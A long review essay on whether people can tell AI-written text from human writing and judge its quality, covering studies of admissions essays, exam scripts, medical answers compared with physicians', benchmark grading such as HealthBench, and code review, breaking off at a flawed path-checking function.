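Ramos's review suggests that most markers can't recognise a chatbot's essay, so they can't set it aside and trust the rest. The review's 30 studies of text, images and voices yielded 34 estimates of accuracy. Of the 24 estimates for text, only two were clearly above 50%. In one, Hungarian-speaking readers correctly judged whether a person or an AI had written a story 66% of the time. In the other, people who knew that their chat partner might be an AI were right 85% of the time, compared with 52% for people who had not been warned. Average accuracy was 58% across the seven studies of texts that readers use to judge competence, such as theses, manuscripts and application statements.

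Ramos searched only Scopus, which can miss preprints and recent computer science, and screened only the 1,200 most relevant of 22,541 records. The studies were too different to pool into one estimate, and seven of them had eight judges or fewer. The count of two in 24 also depends on a cautious calculation of uncertainty, in which Ramos used the number of judges as the sample size, however many texts each one read. For 17 judges who are right 56% of the time, this gives a range of roughly 34% to 76%. If those judges made 325 independent judgments between them, the range would be 51% to 61%. The proper range lies between these, since one person's judgments are not independent. Some of the studies may therefore have found a slight ability that the review doesn't count, though accuracy of 61% would still be of little use to an admissions office.

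For *Death of the Personal Statement* (2026), Vaccaro, Sharma and colleagues took personal statements from the 2019 round of medical school applications, before chatbots were available, and had ChatGPT write new ones from summaries of them. Seventeen people who read applications for medical schools then scored the essays and guessed whether a person or ChatGPT had written each. They were right 56% of the time. They gave the AI essays an average of 5.02 out of 7 and the human ones 4.67, and they were more likely to think a person had written an essay if they scored it highly. Because ChatGPT worked from summaries of the applicants' own essays, its essays probably scored higher because of the prose, not because they described more impressive lives.

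Trainee teachers did no better with school essays. Šindlerová, Vejvodová and Rohlíková asked 60 master's students in education to tell human essays from AI essays written to imitate 17-year-olds. According to Ramos, they were right 49.9% of the time. Experience may help a little. *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (Milička, Marklová and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier study in which experienced teachers did slightly better than novices on good essays by learners of English. The experienced teachers failed on weak essays, apparently because they didn't expect an AI to write badly on purpose.

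The main exception is *Human or Machine?* (Goodman, Lee and colleagues, 2025). Two raters read 50 statements by applicants to a physical therapy programme and 50 by Google's Gemini, and identified 97% and 99% of them correctly. The raters' agreement, a kappa of 0.92, adds no further evidence because it follows from those scores. One rater made three mistakes and the other made one. If the mistakes fell on different statements, the raters disagreed on four of the 100, which gives that kappa.

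Professional knowledge probably doesn't explain those two raters' success. Eight spine surgeons in Ramos's table could not identify AI statements written for their own specialty, and *Evaluation in the Age of AI* (2026) cites a study by Deans and colleagues in which experts reading coursework in their own field barely beat chance. The two raters' material may have been easier to judge. Each saw 50 statements from one model, enough for its habits to become obvious, while the medical school readers judged about 19 essays each, human and AI together. The medical school essays also contained real applicants' experiences, so readers couldn't identify the AI essays by a lack of personal detail. Or the two raters may have known chatbot prose well. No study has directly tested these explanations in physical therapy, but there is good evidence from journalism for the last one.

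### People who know chatbot prose

Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, hired freelancers to read 60 nonfiction articles. Half came from publications such as *National Geographic*, and GPT-4o wrote the other half to the same headlines. Four of the first five readers rarely or never used chatbots for writing. They caught 57% of the AI articles but also labeled about half of the human articles as AI. This was close to guessing, though their average confidence was 4 out of 5. The fifth reader edited AI text every day and was nearly perfect. The researchers then found four more people with similar habits. Together, the five frequent users caught 93% of the AI articles and wrongly flagged 3% of the human ones, without training or feedback.

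The experienced readers mentioned vocabulary in 53% of their explanations, citing words that chatbots overuse, such as "testament" and "crucial". They also noticed lists of exactly three things, vaguely optimistic endings and quotations in which every speaker sounded the same. One reader watched for names, and 63% of the GPT-4o articles did include an Emily or a Sarah. The inexperienced readers mistakenly treated any fancy word or neutral tone as a sign of AI. They also expected people to make fewer grammatical errors than a chatbot, but people make more.

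The researchers ran four more rounds of 60 articles to test whether the readers kept this skill when the model changed or someone tried to disguise the AI text. In one round, they had the AI articles paraphrased. For the last, they paid the five readers to write down their clues, turned these into a guidebook, and told OpenAI's o1-Pro to write articles that would fool someone using the guidebook. The table gives the percentage of AI articles each reader caught and, in brackets, the percentage of human articles they wrongly flagged.

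| Reader | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o, paraphrased | o1-Pro | o1-Pro, disguised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97 (3) | 100 (0) | 100 (0) | 97 (7) | 90 (23) |
| 2 | 97 (0) | 80 (30) | 87 (10) | 90 (10) | 87 (10) |
| 3 | 87 (7) | 100 (0) | 93 (0) | 17 (0) | 0 (3) |
| 4 | 90 (7) | 97 (13) | 100 (10) | 100 (0) | 100 (0) |
| 5 | 93 (0) | 93 (7) | 93 (0) | 93 (0) | 93 (0) |
| Majority of the five | 100 (0) | 100 (0) | 100 (0) | 97 (0) | 100 (0) |

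The majority was wrong about one article in 300. Individual readers were much less reliable. Reader 3 took contractions and slang as signs of a human writer, and o1-Pro used plenty of both. Reader 2, who had never used Claude, wrongly flagged 30% of the human articles in that round as AI-written.

A university would rarely have five such readers for every essay. Suppose a single reader with the group's average scores on GPT-4o checks 200 essays, 20 of them written by AI. That reader would catch about 19 of the 20 and wrongly accuse about six of the 180 honest students, so nearly a quarter of the accusations would be false.

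The newest model in the experiment, o1-Pro, dates from late 2024, and reader 3's collapse shows how quickly a clue can stop working. Newer models still leave traces that software can detect. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) report in *Frontier models need only one text* that the best current models recognise AI text about as well as Pangram, the detector that Chakrabarty and colleagues used on literary prose. Claude Opus 5.5 also identified the company behind 98% of texts generated by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models. These results don't show that frequent users in 2026 can notice the traces too.

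### Training readers, and its cost

People can learn to detect AI writing, at least to some extent. Milička and colleagues showed 254 Czech speakers pairs of short texts, one by a person and one by GPT-4o, and asked which was the human's. Participants who were told after each answer whether they were right became more accurate, and their confidence came to match their accuracy better. Those without feedback made the most mistakes when they felt most confident. But because every pair contained exactly one AI text, the experiment couldn't measure how often a trained reader would wrongly accuse someone of using AI.

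The Open University's *Developing robust assessment in the light of Generative AI developments* describes a study that tested whether training helps markers spot AI-written scripts. Its 43 markers graded batches of eight scripts, not knowing that three in each batch were AI-generated. They then took a short online course on the hallmarks of AI writing and graded a second batch. After the course they caught considerably more of the AI scripts, but they also accused far more real students. The markers said they began to see the hallmarks everywhere. According to NCFE's *Our Assessment Innovation Fund pilot with The Open University*, a summary by the study's funder, the hallmarks did appear in students' own answers, particularly those of weaker students.

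A list of hallmarks may be a poor way to teach people to recognize AI writing. The frequent chatbot users had seen a lot of AI prose and the Czech readers had their mistakes corrected, while the markers took a short course and then had to apply it alone. The studies differ in too many other ways to settle this. Even so, a university that hands out a list of suspicious words should expect to accuse some students who write poorly but did not use AI.

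### AI scripts in real examinations

In all these experiments the readers knew, or soon learned, that a machine might have written some of the work. Markers in an ordinary examination season aren't looking for AI work in the same way. *A real-world test of artificial intelligence infiltration of a university examinations system* (Scarfe, Watcham and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment on such markers at the University of Reading in the summer of 2023. The researchers set up accounts for 33 fictitious students and submitted 63 scripts by GPT-4 to take-home exams in five undergraduate psychology modules. They removed stray reference lists and did some light formatting, but otherwise left the text as it was. The markers knew about ChatGPT from the news and had guidance on spotting misconduct, but they didn't know about the experiment.

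Markers flagged four of the 63 AI scripts for misconduct or poor practice of any kind, and mentioned AI in only two cases. They did not flag the other 59, or 94%. The AI scripts scored on average just over half a degree class higher than the students' scripts, where a class is a band about ten percentage points wide. Only 16% of students' scripts beat the AI's median grade in their module. The AI did worse than students in the one final-year module, but it had only three scripts there, too few to show that it couldn't do advanced work. Some of the 1,134 student scripts may also have come from AI, so the experiment probably didn't compare GPT-4 with students working unaided.

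That evidence came from one department more than three years ago. A smaller, more recent study, *Assessing GPT Performance in a Proof-Based University-Level Course Under Blind Grading* (Ding, Soldà and colleagues, 2025), used two take-home exams in a third-year algorithms course at ETH Zurich. Students had two weeks to devise algorithms and prove that they worked. The first exam had 134 student submissions and the second had 122. For each exam, the researchers added one submission by GPT-4o and one by OpenAI's o1-preview. They picked the best of three AI attempts at each exercise and removed obvious signs of AI formatting.

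The graders mostly couldn't tell the AI's proofs from the students', but they still graded them sensibly. GPT-4o failed, while the stronger o1-preview passed and beat the median student on some exercises. Both models lost marks for unjustified claims and misleading arguments. Four AI submissions are too few to tell us much about how good the models were, but the graders did catch faults without knowing who had made them, in a subject where they could check whether each step followed from the one before.

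### Catching AI use and judging quality

A university may want to identify AI work to enforce a rule against undeclared AI use or to guard against bad work. Only the rule depends on who wrote the essay. If a student breaks it by handing in a chatbot's essay, the marker needs to identify the author even if the essay is flawless. A marker checking whether the essay's account of inflation is right doesn't need to know who wrote it.

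Skill at detecting AI writing doesn't carry over to judging its quality, because the clues are different. Russell and colleagues did not study factual accuracy, since it was not an important clue for their readers. Someone can correctly attribute an article to GPT-4o from the word "testament" and the name Emily without noticing a wrong date. The medical school readers treated quality as a clue to authorship, which misleads when the AI essays are better.

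Language models show a similar gap. *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (Corsi, 2026) tested three leading models on 761 psychology assignments that three British universities had already marked. The models gave the same degree class as the human markers only about half the time, and often misjudged the best and worst work, according to the University of Cambridge's *AI not yet good enough to mark university essays* (2026). These models dated from around April 2026 and were older than the best ones that Desai and colleagues tested for detection, so their age may explain part of the gap. Human marks are also imperfect, and a model that disagrees with them could be right. But it would still be rash to trust a model's marks just because it is good at spotting AI.

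An AI model can write fluent, well-organised prose even when its facts are wrong. A developer who takes such prose as a sign that the model has got the subject right is reasoning like the marker at the start of this section.

### What examiners check instead

When students write under supervision without a chatbot, good writing is again evidence of their own ability. Scarfe and colleagues report that many institutions have returned to in-person exams, and Ding and colleagues recommend more assessment in class. However, take-home exams reward memorisation less and are easier for students with mental health conditions or responsibilities outside university.

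Examiners can also question students orally, asking why they chose one piece of evidence over another or what would change their conclusion. A student who didn't write the essay will struggle to answer. But 15-minute interviews with all 250 students in one of the Reading modules would take more than 60 hours.

Better questions can help where neither is practical. In the Open University study, AI passed every type of question except one, which asked students to play a consultant and apply specific tools from the module. The marking guidance for that question was specific, and the marker applied it strictly. Questions that asked students to reflect on their own work or write for a particular audience also held up fairly well. The AI scripts came from older models, so current models may do better on some of these questions.

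Personal statements were weaker evidence to begin with. Cournoyea, Freeman and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the personal statement in the AI era*, note that they were already an inconsistent predictor of academic performance. Ramos adds that applicants who could pay for professional editing had an advantage long before chatbots, and argues that a statement should count only for the verifiable information it gives about what a candidate has done. For example, an admissions office can call a hospice to confirm that an applicant worked there for two years, however well or badly the applicant describes the work.

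Checking an essay's facts can show whether it is correct, which supervised exams and interviews can't do because they test the student. The guidance for Reading's markers included looking for references that didn't support the claims attached to them. A few markers became suspicious because a reference seemed not to exist. An invented reference may be a clue that AI wrote the essay, but it is also a fault in itself, so a marker who looks it up can deduct marks without settling who wrote the essay.

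## Medical answers: preferred, trusted and sometimes wrong

A patient who asks a chatbot about a lump usually can't check the answer and may act on it the same day. Medicine does have independent checks: a biopsy can settle a diagnosis, a reference book lists which drugs interact, and researchers can track whether patients recover. Because these checks take time and money, most comparisons between doctors and chatbots have instead asked people which answer they think is better.

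### Volunteer doctors against ChatGPT

The best-known comparison used r/AskDocs, a Reddit forum where volunteer health professionals answer strangers' medical questions. In *Comparing Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Patient Questions*, Ayers, Poliak and colleagues (2023) gave ChatGPT (then running on GPT-3.5) 195 questions that a physician had answered on the forum in October 2022. Three health professionals from a team of five read each pair of answers with names removed, chose the better one, and scored both from 1 to 5 for quality and for empathy.

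The evaluators preferred ChatGPT's answer to the physician's in 78.6% of 585 evaluations. On average, they scored ChatGPT's answers 0.87 points higher for quality and 1.5 points higher for empathy. They rated 78.5% of its answers good or very good, compared with 22.1% of the physicians'. The model is long obsolete, but many later studies copied this study's design, including its problems.

The most obvious problem is length, since ChatGPT's answers averaged 211 words and the physicians' averaged 52. When someone who had splashed bleach in an eye asked about going blind, the physician replied that they would probably be fine, told them to flush the eye and gave the number for Poison Control. ChatGPT offered sympathy, explained how to rinse the eye for 15 minutes and described the symptoms that would need a doctor. All three evaluators preferred ChatGPT's answer, and the extra detail was useful.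 But the physician was an unpaid volunteer typing a quick reply and could presumably have explained the rinsing too, so the result partly reflects how much volunteers are willing to write.

Ayers and colleagues checked whether physicians' longer replies did better. ChatGPT's win rate fell to 71.4% against physicians' answers above the median length, and to 62% against the longest quarter. Length, or the effort behind it, therefore explains a good part of the margin. It may explain more than these figures suggest, because an answer needed only about 62 words to be in the longest quarter. Most of those answers were probably still far shorter than ChatGPT's, so the check can't show who would win at equal length.

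Two chatbots wrote longer answers than physicians even when the physicians were paid. In *Comparison of Emotional Content in Text Responses From Physicians and AI Chatbots*, Burns, Bice and colleagues (2026) compared answers to the same questions from a telehealth site that charges for answers. Physicians averaged 194 words, GPT-4o 477 and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash 889. The chatbots' answers were also harder to read, according to standard formulas based on word and sentence length. Nobody in the study chose between the answers, so it is unclear how many readers would prefer the longer ones.

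Evaluators can also prefer a warmer answer to one they rate higher for quality. One of the Reddit questions came from a runner who had hit their head on a metal bar. The physician listed the danger signs and told the runner to rush to an emergency room if any appeared within 24 hours. The three evaluators rated this answer higher for quality than ChatGPT's (4.67 to 4.33), but all of them preferred ChatGPT's, which they rated higher for empathy (4.67 to 2.33). This is only one case, but it shows why asking evaluators which answer they prefer is a poor substitute for asking them separately about the medical content.

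The evaluators were co-authors of the study and didn't check accuracy separately. The 78.6% therefore measures five clinicians' preferences, not how often either side was wrong. Later models have also been rated above physicians on Reddit questions. *Development and Pilot Evaluation of a Standardized and Accessible Rubric (OMNI)* reports that GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro drew fewer negative ratings than replies tagged as physicians' in nine of ten respects, all except references. But those physicians were also replying on a forum, so the result is weak evidence of how the models compare with doctors who have time and the patient's records.

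### Empathy and the stated author

Patients might react differently from clinicians, and might mind being comforted by a machine. Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall (2025), in *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?*, took 65 of Ayers and colleagues' questions and recruited 2,484 people online. They kept the 1,454 who passed attention checks and remembered who had supposedly written the answer. Each person read one question and one answer, imagined being the patient, and rated the answer. The researchers varied the real author and the stated author separately, which gave these average scores for empathy, out of 5:

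| Real author | Presented as a physician's | Presented as a chatbot's |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 3.65 | 3.30 |
| Physician | 2.58 | 2.33 |

ChatGPT's answers labeled as a physician's received the highest scores. The label changed scores by about 0.3 points, much as it did for short stories, while the actual author changed them by about a full point. Ratings of quality and trust followed the same pattern.

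The result shows that Ayers and colleagues' five evaluators weren't unusual in preferring ChatGPT's answers. But the answers were the same, so the physicians' may still have done worse because volunteers wrote them in a hurry. Research assistants who didn't know who had written each answer scored how rushed it seemed, from 1 to 3. The physicians' answers averaged 2.42 and ChatGPT's 1.11. ChatGPT's also contained more reassurance and acknowledgement of the patient's feelings. A doctor with enough time could add both, and a chatbot can add them just as easily when its advice is bad.

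### When the doctors took their time

At Hannover Medical School's drug information centre in Germany, physicians and pharmacists answer colleagues' questions about medicines. A reply typically takes 30 minutes to two hours, and a senior physician approves each one. Krichevsky, Engeli and colleagues (2025), in *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, put 70 of the centre's questions to ChatGPT 3.5, the same generation of model that had beaten the Reddit volunteers. Three evaluators preferred the physicians' answers in 97% to 100% of cases, even though these were shorter, with a median of 77 words against ChatGPT's 186.

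The two studies differ in the effort behind the human answers and in the difficulty of the questions. Nearly all the Hannover questions came from doctors and concerned a particular patient, often taking several drugs. They were also in German, with unexplained medical abbreviations, which probably put ChatGPT at a disadvantage. Easier questions can produce the opposite result. *Patient Education in Bariatric Surgery* deliberately used general questions about weight-loss surgery that chatbots could be expected to answer, and the chatbots scored higher than experts for accuracy and completeness. A win rate in medicine therefore depends heavily on who wrote the human answers and on the questions asked.

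The evaluators in the Hannover test were not supposed to know which answers came from ChatGPT, but they could almost always tell. The researchers had removed names and phrases such as "I am an artificial intelligence", yet when asked which answers were ChatGPT's, two evaluators identified all 70 and the third identified 69. All three had co-written the study. Distrust of chatbots may have lowered ChatGPT's scores. Or the evaluators may have recognised its answers because they were bad, in which case knowing the source would have done little to lower the scores further. It isn't possible to tell from the study which explanation is right.

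The study's evidence about errors is stronger than its evidence about preference, because others can check the errors, whoever wrote the answers. ChatGPT described Actrapid, a brand of insulin, as a painkiller. It also called tazobactam, which doctors give with an antibiotic, a sedative. The physicians' worst mistakes were omissions, such as failing to warn that taking two drugs together raises the risk of bleeding.

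Even so, the evaluators often disagreed about which answers contained an error. The specialist, who had 23 years' experience, found factual errors in 39 of ChatGPT's answers and 12 of the physicians'. A hospital doctor with four years' experience found them in 23 of ChatGPT's answers and five of the physicians'. Some of the difference may be due to strictness, but it also suggests that a less experienced reader would miss more mistakes.

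### Lay readers and doubtful answers

Few patients know what Actrapid is, but they might still sense that an answer is unsound. Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) tested this in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, later published in *NEJM AI*. They took 150 questions that doctors had answered on HealthTap, a telemedicine site, and had GPT-3, a model older than ChatGPT, answer them too. Four physicians judged whether each AI answer was accurate, replying "yes", "maybe" or "no". From these votes, the researchers labelled 56% of the AI answers high in accuracy and 44% low.

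They then showed lay readers a mixture of 30 high-accuracy AI answers, 30 low-accuracy ones and 30 doctors' answers. Each of three experiments recruited 100 people, who read ten answers each. In the first, people guessed whether a doctor or an AI had written each answer. They were right about half the time, and they were just as confident when they were wrong. In the second, people rated the answers without being told anything about the source. Four of them failed a screening check, and the other 96 gave these ratings:

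| | Doctors' answers | High-accuracy AI | Low-accuracy AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged valid | 81% | 95% | 87% |
| Trustworthy (1–5) | 3.85 | 4.26 | 4.06 |
| Complete and satisfactory (1–5) | 3.55 | 4.03 | 3.77 |
| Would follow the advice (1–5) | 3.68 | 4.00 | 3.85 |

Readers rated the low-accuracy AI answers slightly above the doctors' on every measure, though none of those differences was statistically significant. Length can't explain the ratings here, since all three kinds of answer averaged between 40 and 47 words. Clarity might, because readers found the AI answers easier to understand and some of the doctors had typed theirs carelessly. Asked whether lung reduction surgery would fix air trapped under the skin, a doctor answered no, because the usual cause is a collapsed lung and the usual treatment a drainage tube. GPT-3's answer was that the surgery might help but that this was "not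 guaranteed", which sounds prudent and gives a reader without medical training no reason to doubt it.

The numbers also allow a rough estimate of what a lay reader's approval is worth. Readers accepted 95% of the high-accuracy answers and 87% of the low-accuracy ones, so their false positive rate was 87% if the physicians' labels were right. Before anyone reads it, a randomly chosen GPT-3 answer from the original 150 has a 56% chance of being accurate. After a lay reader calls it valid, Bayes' rule gives:

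(0.56 × 0.95) / (0.56 × 0.95 + 0.44 × 0.87) ≈ 0.58

The reader's approval moves the estimate from 56% to 58%, which is next to nothing.

The accuracy labels may be unreliable, however. "Low accuracy" included any answer that one physician called accurate and three called "maybe", so some of these answers may have been incomplete rather than wrong. The physicians also appear to have known that an AI wrote the answers. Other physicians who rated the AI's and the doctors' answers blind found no significant difference in accuracy, while those who knew the source rated the AI's much lower. Lay readers who trusted the AI's and the doctors' answers about equally may therefore have been less mistaken than the paper's title implies. It is still worrying that they gave almost the same ratings to answers that physicians trusted and answers that physicians doubted.

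*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), a small study of newer chatbots, had similar results. Ten lay people and five physicians rated answers to questions written as patients might ask them. The lay people liked all the models about equally. Among ChatGPT's answers, the ones physicians rated more accurate and complete were harder for the lay people to understand. With so few raters, this is weak evidence, but it suggests that patients asked to choose the clearer answer could sometimes choose the less accurate one.

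### Good answers that don't help the user

Even when a model can give the right answer, the patient has to describe the problem well enough to get it and then act on it. Andrew Bean, Rebecca Payne and colleagues at the University of Oxford (2025) tested this whole process in *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*. Doctors wrote ten scenarios about people with symptoms. The researchers asked 1,298 people in the United Kingdom to work out what might be wrong and what to do about it, from treating it at home to calling an ambulance. They randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use.

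The models, working alone with the full scenario, named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in less than 44.2%. They did no better than the control group, which had no assigned model.

The transcripts suggest this happened because people left out important symptoms and the models often gave several possible conditions, some right and some wrong, without making clear which to take seriously. Small changes in wording also affected the advice. Two people described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in similar terms, and a model told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to get emergency care.

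An expert who rates the model's answer sees only one step of this process. Suppose 70% of users give the model enough detail, it then names the right condition 90% of the time, and 60% of users pick that condition out of the reply. Only about 38% of users (0.7 × 0.9 × 0.6) would end up with the right answer, but the expert, who reads answers to well-described problems, would report 90% accuracy.

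Users who know more medicine lose less of a model's accuracy when they work with it. In a randomised trial, *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, 68 students worked through cases of joint and immune disease. Those with a language model put the correct diagnosis first 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without. Medical students know which symptoms to mention and can recognise an implausible suggestion. Bean and colleagues also tested models from 2024, so their finding that the public was no better off may not apply to current ones. Better models could ask users for the missing symptoms.

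Google researchers tried something like that. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (Tan, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 802 American adults to either a chatbot that guided them step by step through preparing for a doctor's appointment or the same model given minimal instructions. After using the guided version, 73.8% felt prepared, compared with 57.0% after the plain one. Clinicians who reviewed conversations without knowing the study's design also judged the guided version's preparation comprehensive more often (67.2%, compared with 50.6% for the plain one).

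Clinicians and patients both favoured the guided chatbot on average, but clinicians' ratings of a conversation weren't significantly correlated with how prepared the patient felt after it. The researchers tested only for correlations stronger than 0.3, so a weaker link may exist. Feeling prepared is also not the same as getting better care. Still, a developer who collected only clinicians' ratings couldn't assume that patients would rate the same conversations similarly.

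Doctors can misuse a good model too. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports on 46 physicians who made 736 decisions about skin conditions with a model's help, not knowing that the researchers had included some cases where its answer or citations were wrong. The physicians became more accurate overall, but some repeated the model's mistakes. Doctors may also be getting less wary of AI. The physicians in Shekar and colleagues' study rated answers lower when they knew an AI had written them. *Doctors Trust AI Consultation Advice as Much as Human Advice, Study Finds* (2026) reports that internal medicine faculty in a randomised study rated AI advice as highly as a human specialist's and adopted it as readily, whichever source the researchers named. That is sensible if the advice is equally good, but it means that doctors no longer check advice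 more carefully when it is labelled as AI.

### HealthBench and its physician-written criteria

OpenAI tried to make medical ratings more precise with HealthBench, a test it released in 2025. The test scores each answer against specific criteria instead of comparing it with another answer. A group of 262 physicians wrote 5,000 health conversations and about 48,000 criteria, each worth positive or negative points. For the bleach question, they might have given 10 points for advising a long rinse with water, 5 for listing the symptoms that need urgent care, and minus 8 for suggesting another chemical to neutralise the bleach. An answer that recommends rinsing but omits the symptoms would earn 10 of 15 possible points, or 67%, regardless of its tone.

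GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, decides whether each answer meets each criterion. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*, OpenAI found that GPT-4.1's verdicts agreed with physicians' about as well as physicians agreed with each other. That is reassuring only if physicians agree well. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed 60,896 physician judgments and found that physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases. Physicians judged the criterion met 77% of the time, so much of their agreement could be chance, and kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is only about 0.36.

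Differences between individual physicians explained only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, so replacing the harshest graders would hardly reduce disagreement. Physicians mostly agreed on clearly good and clearly bad answers and split on the borderline ones. Test designers could address one cause, missing context. The odds of disagreement were about two and a half times as high when a conversation left out relevant facts or was ambiguous, while genuine medical uncertainty had no effect on them.

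OpenAI also tested whether physicians could improve on the models. Physicians wrote some answers from scratch and, for others, started from the models' answers. They improved the answers of models from September 2024, but they could not raise the scores of GPT-4.1 and o3, OpenAI's newest models in April 2025.

If doctors can't improve answers on average, having a doctor edit every answer adds little by this measure. But the average may barely change when a doctor corrects a rare, dangerous mistake. HealthBench also gives higher scores to answers that meet more criteria, so a physician who shortens a long reply to make it usable could lose points. The test shows that physicians no longer raised average HealthBench scores, but they may still have improved answers in ways those averages don't capture.

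The successor, HealthBench Professional, uses 525 cases in which clinicians ask the questions. Physicians writing with unlimited time and internet access scored 43.7, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*. GPT-5.4 scored 59.0 when it ran inside OpenAI's product for clinicians. The physicians didn't regain their lead even without the volunteers' haste, but OpenAI built both the test and the winning product. Among other companies' models, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 47.0 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 43.8, level with the physicians, according to *OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks* in Becker's. The scoring adjusts for length because, as *InclusionMed* (2026) notes, length can influence automated grading.

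*Position* (2026), a paper arguing that medical AI research neglects treatment outcomes, compared all 1,135 criteria in HealthBench Professional with clinical guidelines. It set aside 150 that dealt with things like formatting. Guidelines supported 881 of the other 985 and contradicted 28. These counts are approximate because a language model did much of the sorting, which people then checked. They make it unlikely that the models won by satisfying bad criteria. But guidelines are general advice, and we can't tell what happened to a particular patient from whether an answer followed them.

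### Blind comparisons with stronger models

Physicians mostly can't tell the work of stronger models from their colleagues', and they usually rate it at least as highly. The clearest evidence on correctness comes from *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, late 2024). The researchers gave the written records of 79 emergency patients in Boston to OpenAI's o1 and to two experienced physicians, and asked for possible diagnoses. Two other physicians scored the lists without knowing the source. They answered "can't tell" more than 80% of the time when asked to guess it.

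With only the information available when patients arrived, o1 gave the exact diagnosis or a very close one for 52 patients, while the two physicians did so for 43 and 38. Its lead narrowed when more information was available at admission to a ward, where the numbers were 63, 60 and 54. Unlike a preference vote, this comparison checked answers against a target diagnosis, but it covered one part of the job because neither o1 nor the two physicians examined the patients.

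*Teaching large language models to reason like expert diagnosticians* (Buckley, Conci and colleagues, 2025) describes a harder test of style. The *New England Journal of Medicine* has long published discussions in which an expert reasons through a difficult case. The researchers built a system called CaBot to write such discussions, and gave five physicians 31 pairs, each with one discussion by CaBot and one by the original expert. The physicians identified the author correctly for only 16 of the 62 texts (26%), well below chance. One praised CaBot's "human speech patterns" and detected "AI speech patterns" in the expert's discussion. The physicians also rated CaBot's discussions higher for overall quality of reasoning and for citations.

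CaBot did less well on real unsolved cases. The researchers gave it referral letters for 72 patients whose illnesses earlier doctors had failed to diagnose, and it named the right broad category of disease, or the one specialists suspected, for 50 of them. In a group of 26 letters that didn't already mention the diagnosis, it named the right category for ten patients and ranked the correct diagnosis first for six. That result may still be valuable to people who have gone years without an answer, but it is much weaker than a reader would expect after seeing physicians prefer CaBot's essays to an expert's.

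The AI advantage also varies by kind of quality. In *Bridging the Post-discharge Gap* (2026), physicians who did not know the source scored answers for patients who had left hospital, and they rated all four AI set-ups above the physicians' reference answers. The lead on accuracy was small, with one system averaging 2.45 to the physicians' 2.28, and several individual AI answers were less accurate than the physician's. Completeness accounted for more of the lead. This resembles the Reddit result, where the AI had an obvious advantage in completeness because it could write long answers with little effort.

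Some recent comparisons have dropped the human answers. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026), 149 American physicians compared GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenEvidence, a medical search tool, on questions in their own specialties. They judged accuracy, completeness and three other qualities separately, so an answer couldn't win on accuracy just for being thorough. A third of the physicians also saw the citations. Such a study can help a hospital choose between products, but it can't show whether any of them is better than asking a colleague.

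Trials with patients are only beginning. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) describes a study at one hospital in which physicians watched every conversation. They never had to stop a conversation on the safety grounds set in advance, but in up to six conversations they put something right or filled a gap. Because the researchers didn't follow a similar group of patients who saw only a doctor, we can't tell whether the chatbot led to better diagnoses for these 98.

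## Code and code review: what tests catch and what reviewers catch

Anyone can run a program and see what it does, which makes code easier to check than medical advice. A function that is supposed to add two numbers but returns 6 for 2 and 3 is wrong, however elegant it looks. But running a program tests only the inputs that somebody tried, and it doesn't show whether another programmer could understand the code a year later. Software projects leave those questions to human reviewers. Researchers can therefore compare an independent check with expert opinion on the same piece of code.

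### How a project accepts a change

A programmer who wants to change a shared project usually submits a pull request, a set of proposed edits with a description of their purpose. Automated tests then run the edited program on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. Often a program called a linter also checks formatting and looks for common mistakes. A reviewer reads the edits and comments on them, and then a maintainer, one of the people responsible for the project, decides whether to merge the edits into the main version. On small projects the reviewer and the maintainer are often the same person.

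Tests give the same result whoever wrote the code, but they detect only faults that appear on the inputs somebody chose. A reviewer can notice an input that nobody tested, or twenty lines that repeat what an existing function does. But reviewers get tired, and few work through every path a program could take. A maintainer also has to consider matters outside the edits, such as whether the project needs the feature and who will look after it.

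SWE-bench Verified, a popular benchmark for AI programming, uses only the automated step. It consists of 500 real problems from 12 open-source projects. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, a model receives the problem description and the code as it stood before the original fix, and writes its own fix. Tests that failed before the model's fix should now pass, which shows that the problem is gone, and tests that passed before should still pass, which shows that the fix hasn't broken anything else.

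These tests can also reject good work. Programmers wrote them to check one particular fix, and OpenAI points out that they may therefore be too strict for other solutions. For example, a test might require the exact wording of an error message that isn't in the problem description. Epoch AI estimates that 5% to 10% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified are flawed.

### A function that passes the obvious tests

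Suppose a programmer asks for a function that opens files only if they are inside a folder called `/safedir`. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, include ChatGPT's answer to this request. Its central check comes down to three lines of Python:

```python
def may_open(path):
    full = os.path.abspath(path)
    return full.startswith("/safedir")
```

The second line tidies the path, so that `/safedir/../etc/passwd`, a common trick for escaping a folder, becomes `/etc/passwd`. The third line allows the file if the tidied path starts with `/safedir`. The function passes the obvious tests, which try a file inside the folder, a file outside it, and the escape trick.

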